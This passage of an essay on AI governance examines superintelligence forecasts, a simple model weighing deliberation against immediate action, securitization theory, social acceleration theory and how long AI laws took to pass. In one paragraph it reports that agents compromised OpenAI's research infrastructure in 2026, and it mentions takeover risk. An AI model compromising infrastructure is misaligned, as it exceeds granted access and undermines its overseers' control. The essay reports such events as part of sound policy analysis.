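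Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at some leading labs, but weak evidence about how long that will continue. Better tests may not arrive soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Short forecasts, long forecasts and normal technology

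The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario, and Cotra's extrapolation gives a much shorter timeline than the scenario's team has projected.

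Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast in late November, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Patel had seen the same news that autumn. They differ mostly because they disagree about what happens when one part of research becomes much easier and the rest doesn't. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues report the same split at an expert workshop in July 2025, where some observers saw the start of fully automated research and others saw an extension of ordinary software tools.

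Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new capability matters to the world only after people have built products on it and organisations have changed how they work to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. They focus less on the date a capability arrives, and want institutional reform and more effort on society's resilience.

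If they are right, most of a capability's consequences will come later than the capability itself, and democracies can use the time in between. That is a strong reply to urgency about jobs or economic growth, but a weaker one to urgency about the dangers that the lab employees and Yudkowsky have in mind. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or tax offices to reorganise, and a person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy of a model. The three authors take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

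None of these forecasts estimates s, the time the smaller body would need, or f, the time the fastest acceptable alternative would need. A predicted date for superintelligence also isn't a predicted date for catastrophe, and most forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### How earlier deadlines fared

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. Nobody paused, and no catastrophe followed. This outcome, which people often cite as a sign of a false alarm, is weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk of irreversible disaster had been 2.5% a month, the world would still have had an 86% chance of getting through those six months, and about a one in three chance of getting from March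 2023 to December 2026. At 10% a month, the chance of getting to December 2026 would have been about 1%. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against the view that the risk was already 10% a month in 2023, but it can't rule out a much smaller risk, or one that has only recently begun to grow.

Forecasts for the technology itself have mostly been accurate, and several milestones came early. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and by its own measurements it did. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, and the paper predicted that in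 under a decade agents would handle a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later update in which the doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months, which raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to more than tenfold.

Political predictions, such as Aschenbrenner's that the labs will merge, have been less accurate so far. The people who said AI would improve very fast have mostly been right about that, but this doesn't make them reliable about what governments will do or when harm will come. The case for bypassing democratic deliberation depends on those predictions too.

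### When waiting is worth the risk

A small model shows what would have to be true for the hurry to pay off. Suppose that acting today picks the right measure with probability q0, and that deliberating for n months raises the probability to q1. In each month of delay there is a probability h of irreversible harm that the right measure would have prevented. Deliberating is better if

(1 − h)^n × q1 > q0

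so the break-even monthly risk is 1 − (q0/q1)^(1/n). With q0 = 0.6, q1 = 0.7 and n = 6, it is about 2.5%. At a risk of 1% a month, deliberating succeeds with probability 0.66 and acting at once with 0.60. At 5% a month, deliberating drops to 0.51. Keeping q0 at 0.6 and varying the rest gives these break-even risks:

| Probability of the right choice after deliberating | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
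|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.70 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Any risk from waiting is a reason to act now if deliberation wouldn't improve the choice at all. When deliberation would improve it, halving the time it takes roughly doubles the rate of risk at which it is still worthwhile. A faster public process can therefore strengthen the case for democratic deliberation as much as a more optimistic forecast can.

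The forecasts fall on both sides of the 2.5% line. Spread evenly over the 25 months to the end of 2028, Erdil's 20% comes to about 0.9% a month. If Patel's "couple of years" means even odds over the same period, it comes to 2.7%. Even odds of superintelligence within 12 months, the date from Cotra's naive extrapolation, would give 5.6%. But these are monthly chances that the capability arrives. If one arrival in three led to irreversible harm that an early measure could have averted, Patel's figure would fall to 0.9% and Cotra's to 1.9%, and six months of deliberation would be worth it on all three views. Someone who thinks such harm is nearly certain once the capability exists would act at once on Patel's dates. Disagreement about what follows from the capability can therefore matter as much as disagreement about when it arrives.

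Verbal warnings are hard to place on this scale. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to 12 months. If that means 10% over a year, the monthly risk is 0.9%, which favours deliberating, but if it means 30%, the monthly risk is 2.9%, which favours acting. Kornbluh concludes that time is running out and asks for faster lawmaking, with firm deadlines for the agencies, rather than bypassing the legislature.

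Spreading the risk evenly over time may also make waiting look more dangerous than it is. If the capability is 18 months away, most of the risk comes at the end, and the first six months of deliberation add very little.

A government could also impose a temporary measure now and deliberate before making a final decision. If the measure removes a share r of the monthly risk h, then (1 − r) × h replaces h in the formula. With r = 80%, the break-even risk rises from 2.5% to 12.7%, far above even Cotra's 5.6%. Imposing the measure quickly can still bypass deliberation, but much less so, because the main question stays open.

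OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 that a lab can do this within days. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The same episode is also a reason not to set r too high. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This shift matters only if the danger came from the research as a whole rather than from Astra alone.

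Labs could get around limits on pretraining loss in a similar way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that labs agree on such limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, and would use the time to find better ways of training. The risk would then jump when the limit was lifted.

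The model also tacitly assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. Suppose instead that there is a chance y that people notice a wrong measure and can undo it in time to deliberate for six months and try once more, whether they chose the measure in haste or after deliberating. Acting first is then better only if y is above about 76% at a risk of 1% a month, or about 24% at 2% a month. Above the break-even risk, acting first is better even if mistakes are permanent.

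The value of y depends on the measure. A lab that suspends a training run by mistake can resume it after losing some weeks. It can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone may have a copy. A crash programme is hard to undo because cancelling it doesn't end the rival programme it provoked, and the officials or companies that gained power from it would have to agree to give that power up. People who invoke urgency to speed AI up are therefore usually asking for something harder to reverse than people who invoke it for a short pause. A permanent ban enforced by worldwide surveillance would also be hard to reverse, which is what Bostrom fears about "turnkey totalitarianism".

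## Securitization theory: declaring AI an existential threat

Before a country treats AI as an emergency, somebody has to present it as a threat grave enough to justify breaking the ordinary rules, and other people have to agree. Scholars of international relations call this process securitization, and a forecaster's estimate of the monthly risk can't replace it. Securitization theory explains how a small body can get permission to act alone (step 6 of the urgency argument) whether or not the five steps before it are true.

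### How securitization works

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025), they were reacting to colleagues who wanted to extend security from armies to poverty, human rights and the environment. The three worried that this would encourage excessive responses outside the control of law and politics, so they reserved the word "security" for matters of survival and asked how an issue comes to count as one.

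Most public issues are political in the ordinary sense. People argue about them, and governments deal with them under the usual procedures. Moving an issue beyond those procedures takes five elements. A speaker, usually somebody with authority such as a minister, declares that something is in danger. This thing is called the referent object, and it can be a state, an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem. The speaker claims that the danger is existential, so the object won't survive unless somebody acts at once, and asks for an exceptional measure that the ordinary rules wouldn't allow, such as suspending civil rights. Finally, an audience, which may be the public or only a few politicians or generals, accepts both the claim and the measure.

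If the audience isn't persuaded, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move". In E-International Relations' *Interview*, the security scholar Rita Floyd also distinguishes rhetorical securitization, in which the audience consents and little else happens, from full securitization, in which the speaker or someone under the speaker's power then acts differently. Floyd cites individual states' responses to Covid-19 as an example of full securitization.

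The 1998 book uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as naming a ship, instead of describing it. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq objected that this gives too much importance to the words. The same warning may succeed or fail depending on what the listeners have recently experienced and how much power they and the speaker have. He also distinguished the public's moral support from the formal support of a body, such as a parliament, that can grant the powers the speaker wants.

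The theory describes how people frame threats and can't be used to determine whether a threat is real. Far more people die in traffic accidents each year than in terrorist attacks, yet after 2001 governments cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The comparison shows that emergency measures aren't determined by the number of deaths, but it doesn't help estimate the risk from AI. Showing that a warning about superintelligence is a securitizing move gives no reason to think the warning is false.

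### Sanders declares an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency" and called for "immediate and bold action from Congress". His speech contained most of the elements that securitization theory describes.

Sanders had political standing but, as he admitted, was "not an expert", so he relied on the authority of people who were. His prepared remarks cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several company chiefs and more than 1,000 scientists, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*. The main referent object was humanity. Sanders saw "a real possibility" that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He also spoke of jobs, privacy, democracy and children's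 well-being, which are serious concerns but mostly not existential ones. He hedged his claim by allowing that the experts' fears might be misplaced and saying he would "rather be safe than sorry".

The audience is harder to identify. Sanders pointed to the November midterms, in which voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Those votes show public unhappiness with the industry, but a person can vote against a data centre over its noise or electricity use without believing that AI could kill everyone. Congress, whose formal support Sanders needed, held no vote after the speech. The bill he wanted, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, had been in a Senate committee since September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

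The speech did not lead to exceptional powers, for two reasons. First, only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and Trump had said he wasn't worried about the recent technology outages that Sanders cited as a warning sign. Gioino compares the speech to loudly declaring bankruptcy in a crowded office. The comparison is fair as a point of law, but it leaves out the second reason, which is that Sanders hadn't asked for emergency powers. He asked Congress to pass a statute. Sanders, an independent, plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when the Democrats will control both chambers. A permanent ban on a technology would be drastic, but Congress would pass it through the ordinary legislative process.

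Sanders was therefore using the language of emergency to get the legislature to deliberate sooner. His earlier bill for a moratorium on data centres had a similar aim, "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The risk is that a speaker who persuades people there is an emergency doesn't control how others respond to it. A president who agreed that there was an emergency could declare one and then choose a quite different measure, such as putting the leading labs under government direction.

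### A threat to humanity or to the nation

It matters who or what is supposed to be in danger. Buzan and Wæver later introduced the term macrosecuritization for cases in which many smaller security claims are organised around a global threat. Speakers who warn of such threats usually speak for humanity. There have been warnings of this kind about AI, but also warnings that one country will lose to another.

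| | AI as a threat to humanity | A rival's AI as a threat to the nation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speakers | AI researchers, lab employees | Defence bodies, advocates of a crash programme |
| What is in danger | Everyone | The United States and its allies |
| The danger | People lose control of AI | China builds the strongest AI first |
| Who must be persuaded | Several great powers | One government |
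| Measures | A pause, a treaty, inspections | A crash programme, export controls, fewer rules |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both framings in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes such as "adversary" and "regulation". Most of the technical texts presented humanity as being in danger. The clearest case was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was an exception, because it presents the "free world" as in danger from rivals such as China.

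Government texts varied with the office that wrote them. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentioned China 696 times, "militarization" made up 10.7% of the codings and "regulation" 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.6% and 20.3%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe the commission's language as threat-based, since it names an enemy and calls for extraordinary action. They describe the order's language as risk-based, since it presents diffuse dangers that officials manage through continuing regulation. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as a matter of ordinary politics.

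A national security commission can be expected to write about the military, so the contrast between the two documents is less surprising than the percentages suggest. The counts can't show whether any audience was persuaded, but they do suggest a mismatch. In this sample, the people who speak for humanity are mostly researchers, who have no power to give orders, while the national framing comes from bodies close to the defence budget. By 2024, a commission advising Congress on China had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI.

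The national framing also supports removing rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls giving up safeguards to stay ahead of China the "AI Regulation Sacrifice" and examines the assumptions behind it. People who fear losing control of AI, by contrast, usually want more rules.

The two framings don't always conflict. A government might make its AI companies limit what their models can do in biology to protect its own citizens, and everyone else would be safer too. It might order labs to guard their model weights against Chinese spies, which could also keep the weights from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how speakers describe the threat and which measures they attach to it.

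National claims can fail as well. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) discusses American attempts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms that have had good everyday experience with the hardware may not accept abstract warnings about its danger. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but it fits Balzacq's point about audiences.

### Why warnings on behalf of humanity tend to fail

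The political scientist Nathan Sears asked in his dissertation why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. According to the abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world authority can speak or act for humanity. They may act together if they come to see humanity as the thing in danger, but if each sees its own nation as the thing in danger, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

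Sears argued that which view wins depends on the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups pressing each view, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. The atomic talks failed. The convention banned a class of weapons, although the Soviet Union later violated it on a large scale. Sears's explanation is plausible, but three cases, one of them unfinished, are too few to show which influence matters most or whether any of them would decide the outcome for AI.

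Later work reaches similar conclusions. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They argue that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as lasting conditions. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why the atomic bomb still exists. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, recounts that leading scientists called for international control at the start, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had formed around the weapon and getting rid of it had become very hard. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest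 to control when its dangers are least clear.

The bomb also shows how every leader can tolerate a risk that is unacceptable over a century. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, it would be 63% over a hundred years but only about 4% over a four-year presidential term. AI may be similar if each new model adds a small risk and a large profit. This history supports acting before there is a consensus. It also gives reason to doubt that a stronger warning will produce a treaty, since the scientists of 1945 did not get one even after the bomb had been used on two cities.

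Agreement is harder still if the powers use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on official AI texts from the EU, the US and China published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 tokens along each text and measured which words turned up together more often than chance would predict. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

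NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. Two words that each occur in 10% of windows, and together in 5%, score 0.54. The word that scored highest with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the word that scored highest with *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24).

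Part of the difference probably comes from the documents. The EU material includes a long statute, the AI Act, while the American material includes an executive order and the Chinese material a diplomatic initiative, and lawyers and diplomats write differently in any country. Guo and Zhang also start from the premise that all three powers have securitized AI, which is doubtful for the EU under the 1998 definition. Officials can evidently discuss AI safety at length without declaring an emergency. The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative process, and the terms that dominate the EU network, such as "conformity assessment" and "technical documentation", belong to routine product certification.

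Even a successful appeal to humanity has critics. Sears wanted governments to adopt "existential security", a policy with humankind as its referent object. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether this would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The same worry applies to the worldwide surveillance Bostrom describes, which would monitor everyone in order to protect them.

### When is it justified?

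Wæver generally prefers desecuritization, the theory's term for moving issues back into ordinary politics. A post on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva links the theory to an agenda that treats security as "a failure of the political process". Wæver has warned that states may exploit securitization to extend their own power. Other scholars reply that some dangers, such as climate change, are so serious that governments should securitize them to mobilize enough resources. People who fear extinction from AI can make the same argument.

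Floyd tries to say when each side is right. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, adapts the rules of just war theory and gives five conditions for starting a securitization:

1. An existential threat objectively exists, with a high enough probability.
2. The thing in danger deserves protection. A political order qualifies only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. Whoever acts sincerely intends to protect it.
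4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
5. The exceptional measure has a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

Once securitization has begun, officials must aim their measures only at the threat, choose the effective measures that do the least harm, and respect certain human rights. When the threat is over, they must stop, preferably in public, and try to prevent a relapse.

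The first condition requires something securitization theory can't supply, so people who apply it to AI have to go back to the forecasts. The fifth resembles the earlier comparison between acting today and deliberating for n months, and in those terms it requires q0 > (1 − h)^n × q1. The fourth adds the damage that emergency measures do even when they work, which the formula leaves out.

The list requires neither the audience's consent nor a legitimate authority. Floyd leaves out legitimate authority because bodies other than states can securitize, and thinks the second and third conditions already stop people from doing it for their own benefit. This seems too weak for AI, because a company could sincerely believe that humanity is in danger, meet all five conditions and still have no standing to decide for anyone else. The criminologist Ian Loader, a contributor to Floyd's symposium, finds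 the omission of the audience surprising. He adds that security officials often deny that they are securitizing anything, so they may say that the conditions don't apply to them.

Meeting the conditions makes exceptional measures permissible, not obligatory. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that a duty arises only after somebody has tried less harmful options at least once and they have failed. Trying an option means putting an ordinary measure in place, so debating the problem doesn't count. A bill stuck in committee is therefore not evidence that legislation on superintelligence has failed. Floyd allows an exception when there is already enough evidence that the alternatives would fail, as when missiles are on their way and it is too late for diplomacy. Anyone who claims this exception for AI has to show that no ordinary measure could work in time, which is step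 5 of the urgency argument.

Many proposals don't need an emergency. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines live with similar rules. They think a system in which a government registers, monitors and controls every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. Such a system would also be hard to end under Floyd's rules, under which exceptional measures end when the threat does. The article on the bomb expresses doubt that AI alignment will be a single problem that stays solved. If it isn't, officials could always say, perhaps truthfully, that the threat remains.

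## Social acceleration theory: why democracy looks slow

Step 2 of the urgency argument is that the ordinary democratic process is too slow for AI. People who think so usually point to a stalled bill. Social acceleration theory offers a more general reason: technology, social change and everyday life keep speeding up, while deliberation takes about as long as it ever did. If that is right, electing a better Congress won't close the gap.

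### Three kinds of acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three ways in which people say life is getting faster. Technological acceleration is faster transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change means that occupations, institutions and relationships don't last as long, so a worker may change trades several times, whereas earlier generations followed their parents into one. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people fit more into each day and still feel short of time. Rosa (2013) points out in *Social Acceleration* that this last kind is odd, because faster machines ought to give people more free time. But people can use up the time they save by doing more. For example, someone who writes an email in half the time a letter took, but writes four times as many, spends twice as long on correspondence.

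Rosa (2013), in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, complains that most writers study one of the three kinds of acceleration and treat the others as part of it. People arguing about AI make a similar mistake when they infer from rapid progress in the models that society will change just as rapidly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the models are improving rapidly but doubt that this means society will change at the same pace.

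The theory's political claim is that democracy falls out of step with the rest of society, which Rosa calls desynchronisation. The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin made the same point in a 1997 essay, "What Time Is It?". *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (Saward 2015) quotes his complaint that political time is "out of synch" with the economy and popular culture, where innovation and obsolescence set the pace. Democratic politics takes longer because people with different interests have to hear one another out. Rosa adds that as technology and the economy speed up, politics gets less time to decide each issue. In the urgency argument's terms, T shrinks and f stays the same.

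Wolin warned against giving up the tempo of deliberation for that of the economy, and did not conclude that a smaller body should take over. The theory also supplies no figures for T or f. In *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on how acceleration affects democratic problem-solving, van Kersbergen says the theory "lacks causal and empirical precision". The theory may be right about the trend of the last 150 years and still not help in deciding whether a particular law will come too late.

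### Why speed favours executives

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, the political scientist William Scheuerman explains how acceleration could shift power within a government. He starts from the separation of powers, under which executives were supposed to react quickly and legislatures and courts to be more deliberate. Legislatures write general rules for cases that haven't come up yet, so they need to be able to roughly foresee the future. When conditions change fast, those rules go out of date sooner and more problems arise that no rule covers. The executive can deal with these problems at once, and each time it does, it gains a little power without having to seize it.

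Scheuerman's *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* makes a similar argument about constitutions. Nineteenth-century American states wrote detailed railway provisions into their constitutions, and many were soon obsolete. Judges also adapt old clauses, sometimes so boldly that they in effect write new ones. Speed therefore favours any institution that can change the rules without consulting many people, including a supreme court as well as a president.

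AI laws contain fragile predictions of this kind. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026). The computing threshold is based on the prediction that dangerous models will need at least that much computing. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less, the law will miss some of the models its sponsors were worried about. The amended Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so an agency can respond to some changes without a new statute (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a small example of the shift Scheuerman describes, except that the legislature authorised it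 and can reverse it.

Scheuerman regards the shift as a danger and wants to strengthen deliberation by legislatures and citizens. The article on constitutions opens with a 1935 passage in which the philosopher John Dewey said that industry changes fastest, politics follows at a distance and law lags even further behind. A complaint more than ninety years old is a weak reason to suspend the ordinary process now. Legislatures responded to the crises of Dewey's time by passing far more statutes. But they could usually wait until after the event to respond, and the people most worried about AI think legislatures can't wait this time.

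### Too late or too early

Lawyers who study technology use the term "pacing problem" for the lag that arises when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Faster lawmaking would be enough if this lag were the only difficulty.

The Collingridge dilemma, which the history of the atomic bomb illustrates, is harder to escape. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its effects to say what controls it needs. By the time people know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. If a legislature speeds up to avoid this difficulty, it has to act before it knows what controls are needed.

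The EU's AI Act shows what a quick law might have left out. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A law finished within a year of the proposal would probably have said little about the systems people now worry about most. But passing a simple law early and amending it later might still have been better than one long negotiation.

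Collingridge himself advised keeping decisions easy to correct, because forecasts of a technology's effects are often wrong. This advice favours measures that leave a high chance of undoing a mistake in time.

### How long four AI laws took

The table gives dates for the AI Act, two American state laws and the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act. For the EU laws, the vote is the European Parliament's. The last two columns are in months.

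| Law | Proposed | Passed by vote | Signed or adopted | Applies from | Proposal to vote | Vote to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, first bans | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Mar 2024 | May 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 35 | 11 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Mar 2024 | May 2024 | 2 Dec 2027 (originally 2 Aug 2026) | 35 | 45 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in products | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Mar 2024 | May 2024 | 2 Aug 2028 (originally 2 Aug 2027) | 35 | 53 |
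| California SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 12 Sep 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 8 | 4 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 Mar 2025 | 12 Jun 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 3 | 19 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | 19 Nov 2025 | 16 Jun 2026 | 29 Jun 2026 | 27 Jul 2026 | 7 | 1 |

If T were six months, none of these laws would have applied in time. If T were twelve months, the Omnibus and SB 53 would have, SB 53 by six days. Two years would have been enough for the RAISE Act but not for even the first bans in the AI Act. Step 2 is therefore true of ordinary lawmaking on the shortest forecasts and mostly false on forecasts of several years, except in the EU. However, the totals include several kinds of delay besides deliberation.

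Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act 99 days after its introduction, and the bill took another 180 days to reach Governor Kathy Hochul, according to its record in Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). State procedure gave Hochul until the end of the year, and New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers amend it afterwards, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the softer final version to pressure from technology companies. Both may be true, in which case some of this time went to improving the law and some to lobbying, but the dates don't show how much went to each.

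The legislature passed the bill about 15% of the way through the 667 days from introduction to application. Scheuerman's theory would predict a slow legislature and a quick executive, but New York had the reverse. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the bill's sponsors as Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who a year later joined the legislators asking the labs to pace themselves. Their doubts about the speed of government are understandable, but their own chambers were not the main cause of the delay.

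California was slower than it looks. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates SB 53 from January 2025, but the effort began in February 2024 with a more sweeping bill, SB 1047, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill amid industry opposition. Counting from SB 1047, California took about 23 months. The time between the two bills wasn't all lost, because SB 53 built on recommendations that a state working group published in June 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

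The AI Act is the best case for step 2, since it took 35 months to get from proposal to Parliament's vote. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) shows that the Council took until December 2022 to settle its position and Parliament took until June 2023. But the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will not apply until almost 80 months after the proposal. Negotiation before the vote took less than half of that time. After the vote, formalities took under five months, lawmakers had already allowed 24 more for companies to prepare, and the Omnibus added another 16.

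A lack of technical standards was one reason for the last 16 months of delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write standards that companies could follow to show compliance. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. This was specialised technical work done largely out of public view, so handing the whole subject to experts would not have removed the delay and might have produced more like it.

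The Omnibus was the fast case. It was proposed on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It came into force 250 days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. In the announcement, which appears in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Cypriot minister said it showed that Europe could act with "unity, ambition and speed". The law did pass quickly, but postponing a rule is easier than writing one. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only given itself more time.

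The same law also bans AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban following a scandal over the chatbot Grok, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. It took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. A legislature can evidently respond to a visible harm within a year or so when it broadly agrees on the answer, but that is soon enough only if society can recover from the first instances of the harm.

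According to 張, Congress had enacted no statute setting general rules for private AI systems as of 4 November 2026, so the table omits it. Congress is deadlocked, so counting the months without a law would not measure how long it needs to deliberate. Meanwhile, Illinois had become the third state to enact a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What a shortcut would save

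Some of the time in the table would remain if an official had decided alone. New York had to set up an office to register developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit only in November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A decree with the same content would have needed the same staff. Let d be the time a legislature spends on a bill, w the time lost to vetoes, lobbying and waiting, and i the time needed to put the rules into effect. Then

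f = d + w + i

An official acting alone needs time e to decide, plus i. Acting alone therefore saves d + w − e if it avoids all the waiting, and only d − e if it avoids none. For the RAISE Act, d was about three months out of 22. The waiting, w, may remain because companies can lobby a governor or a president too, and Trump dropped a planned order on AI in May 2026 without Congress's involvement. A simple order to stop a training run would have a much smaller i than a system of registration and reporting, so acting alone would save a larger share of the total time.

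### Speed as a political choice

Saward objects mainly that the theory leaves out what politicians do. How fast something moves is a poor guide to how hard it is to govern. Governments have handled climate change badly although it is slow, and they can often regulate fast-moving investment within their own borders. Politicians also choose how urgent to appear. A mayor may promise immediate action in public and consult widely in private, or seem calm and methodical while pushing through a quick decision.

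People's expectations can also make democracy look slow. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* describes democratic systems struggling to meet the demand for speed from a culture used to instant gratification. In the review *Democracy in an age of emergencies*, Mills (2025) says the British political theorist Jonathan White finds an "air of finality" in contemporary politics, as crises make people feel that time is running out. A parliament can look slow to people in this mood even when it has time to spare, though a deadline that suits a politician may still be real.

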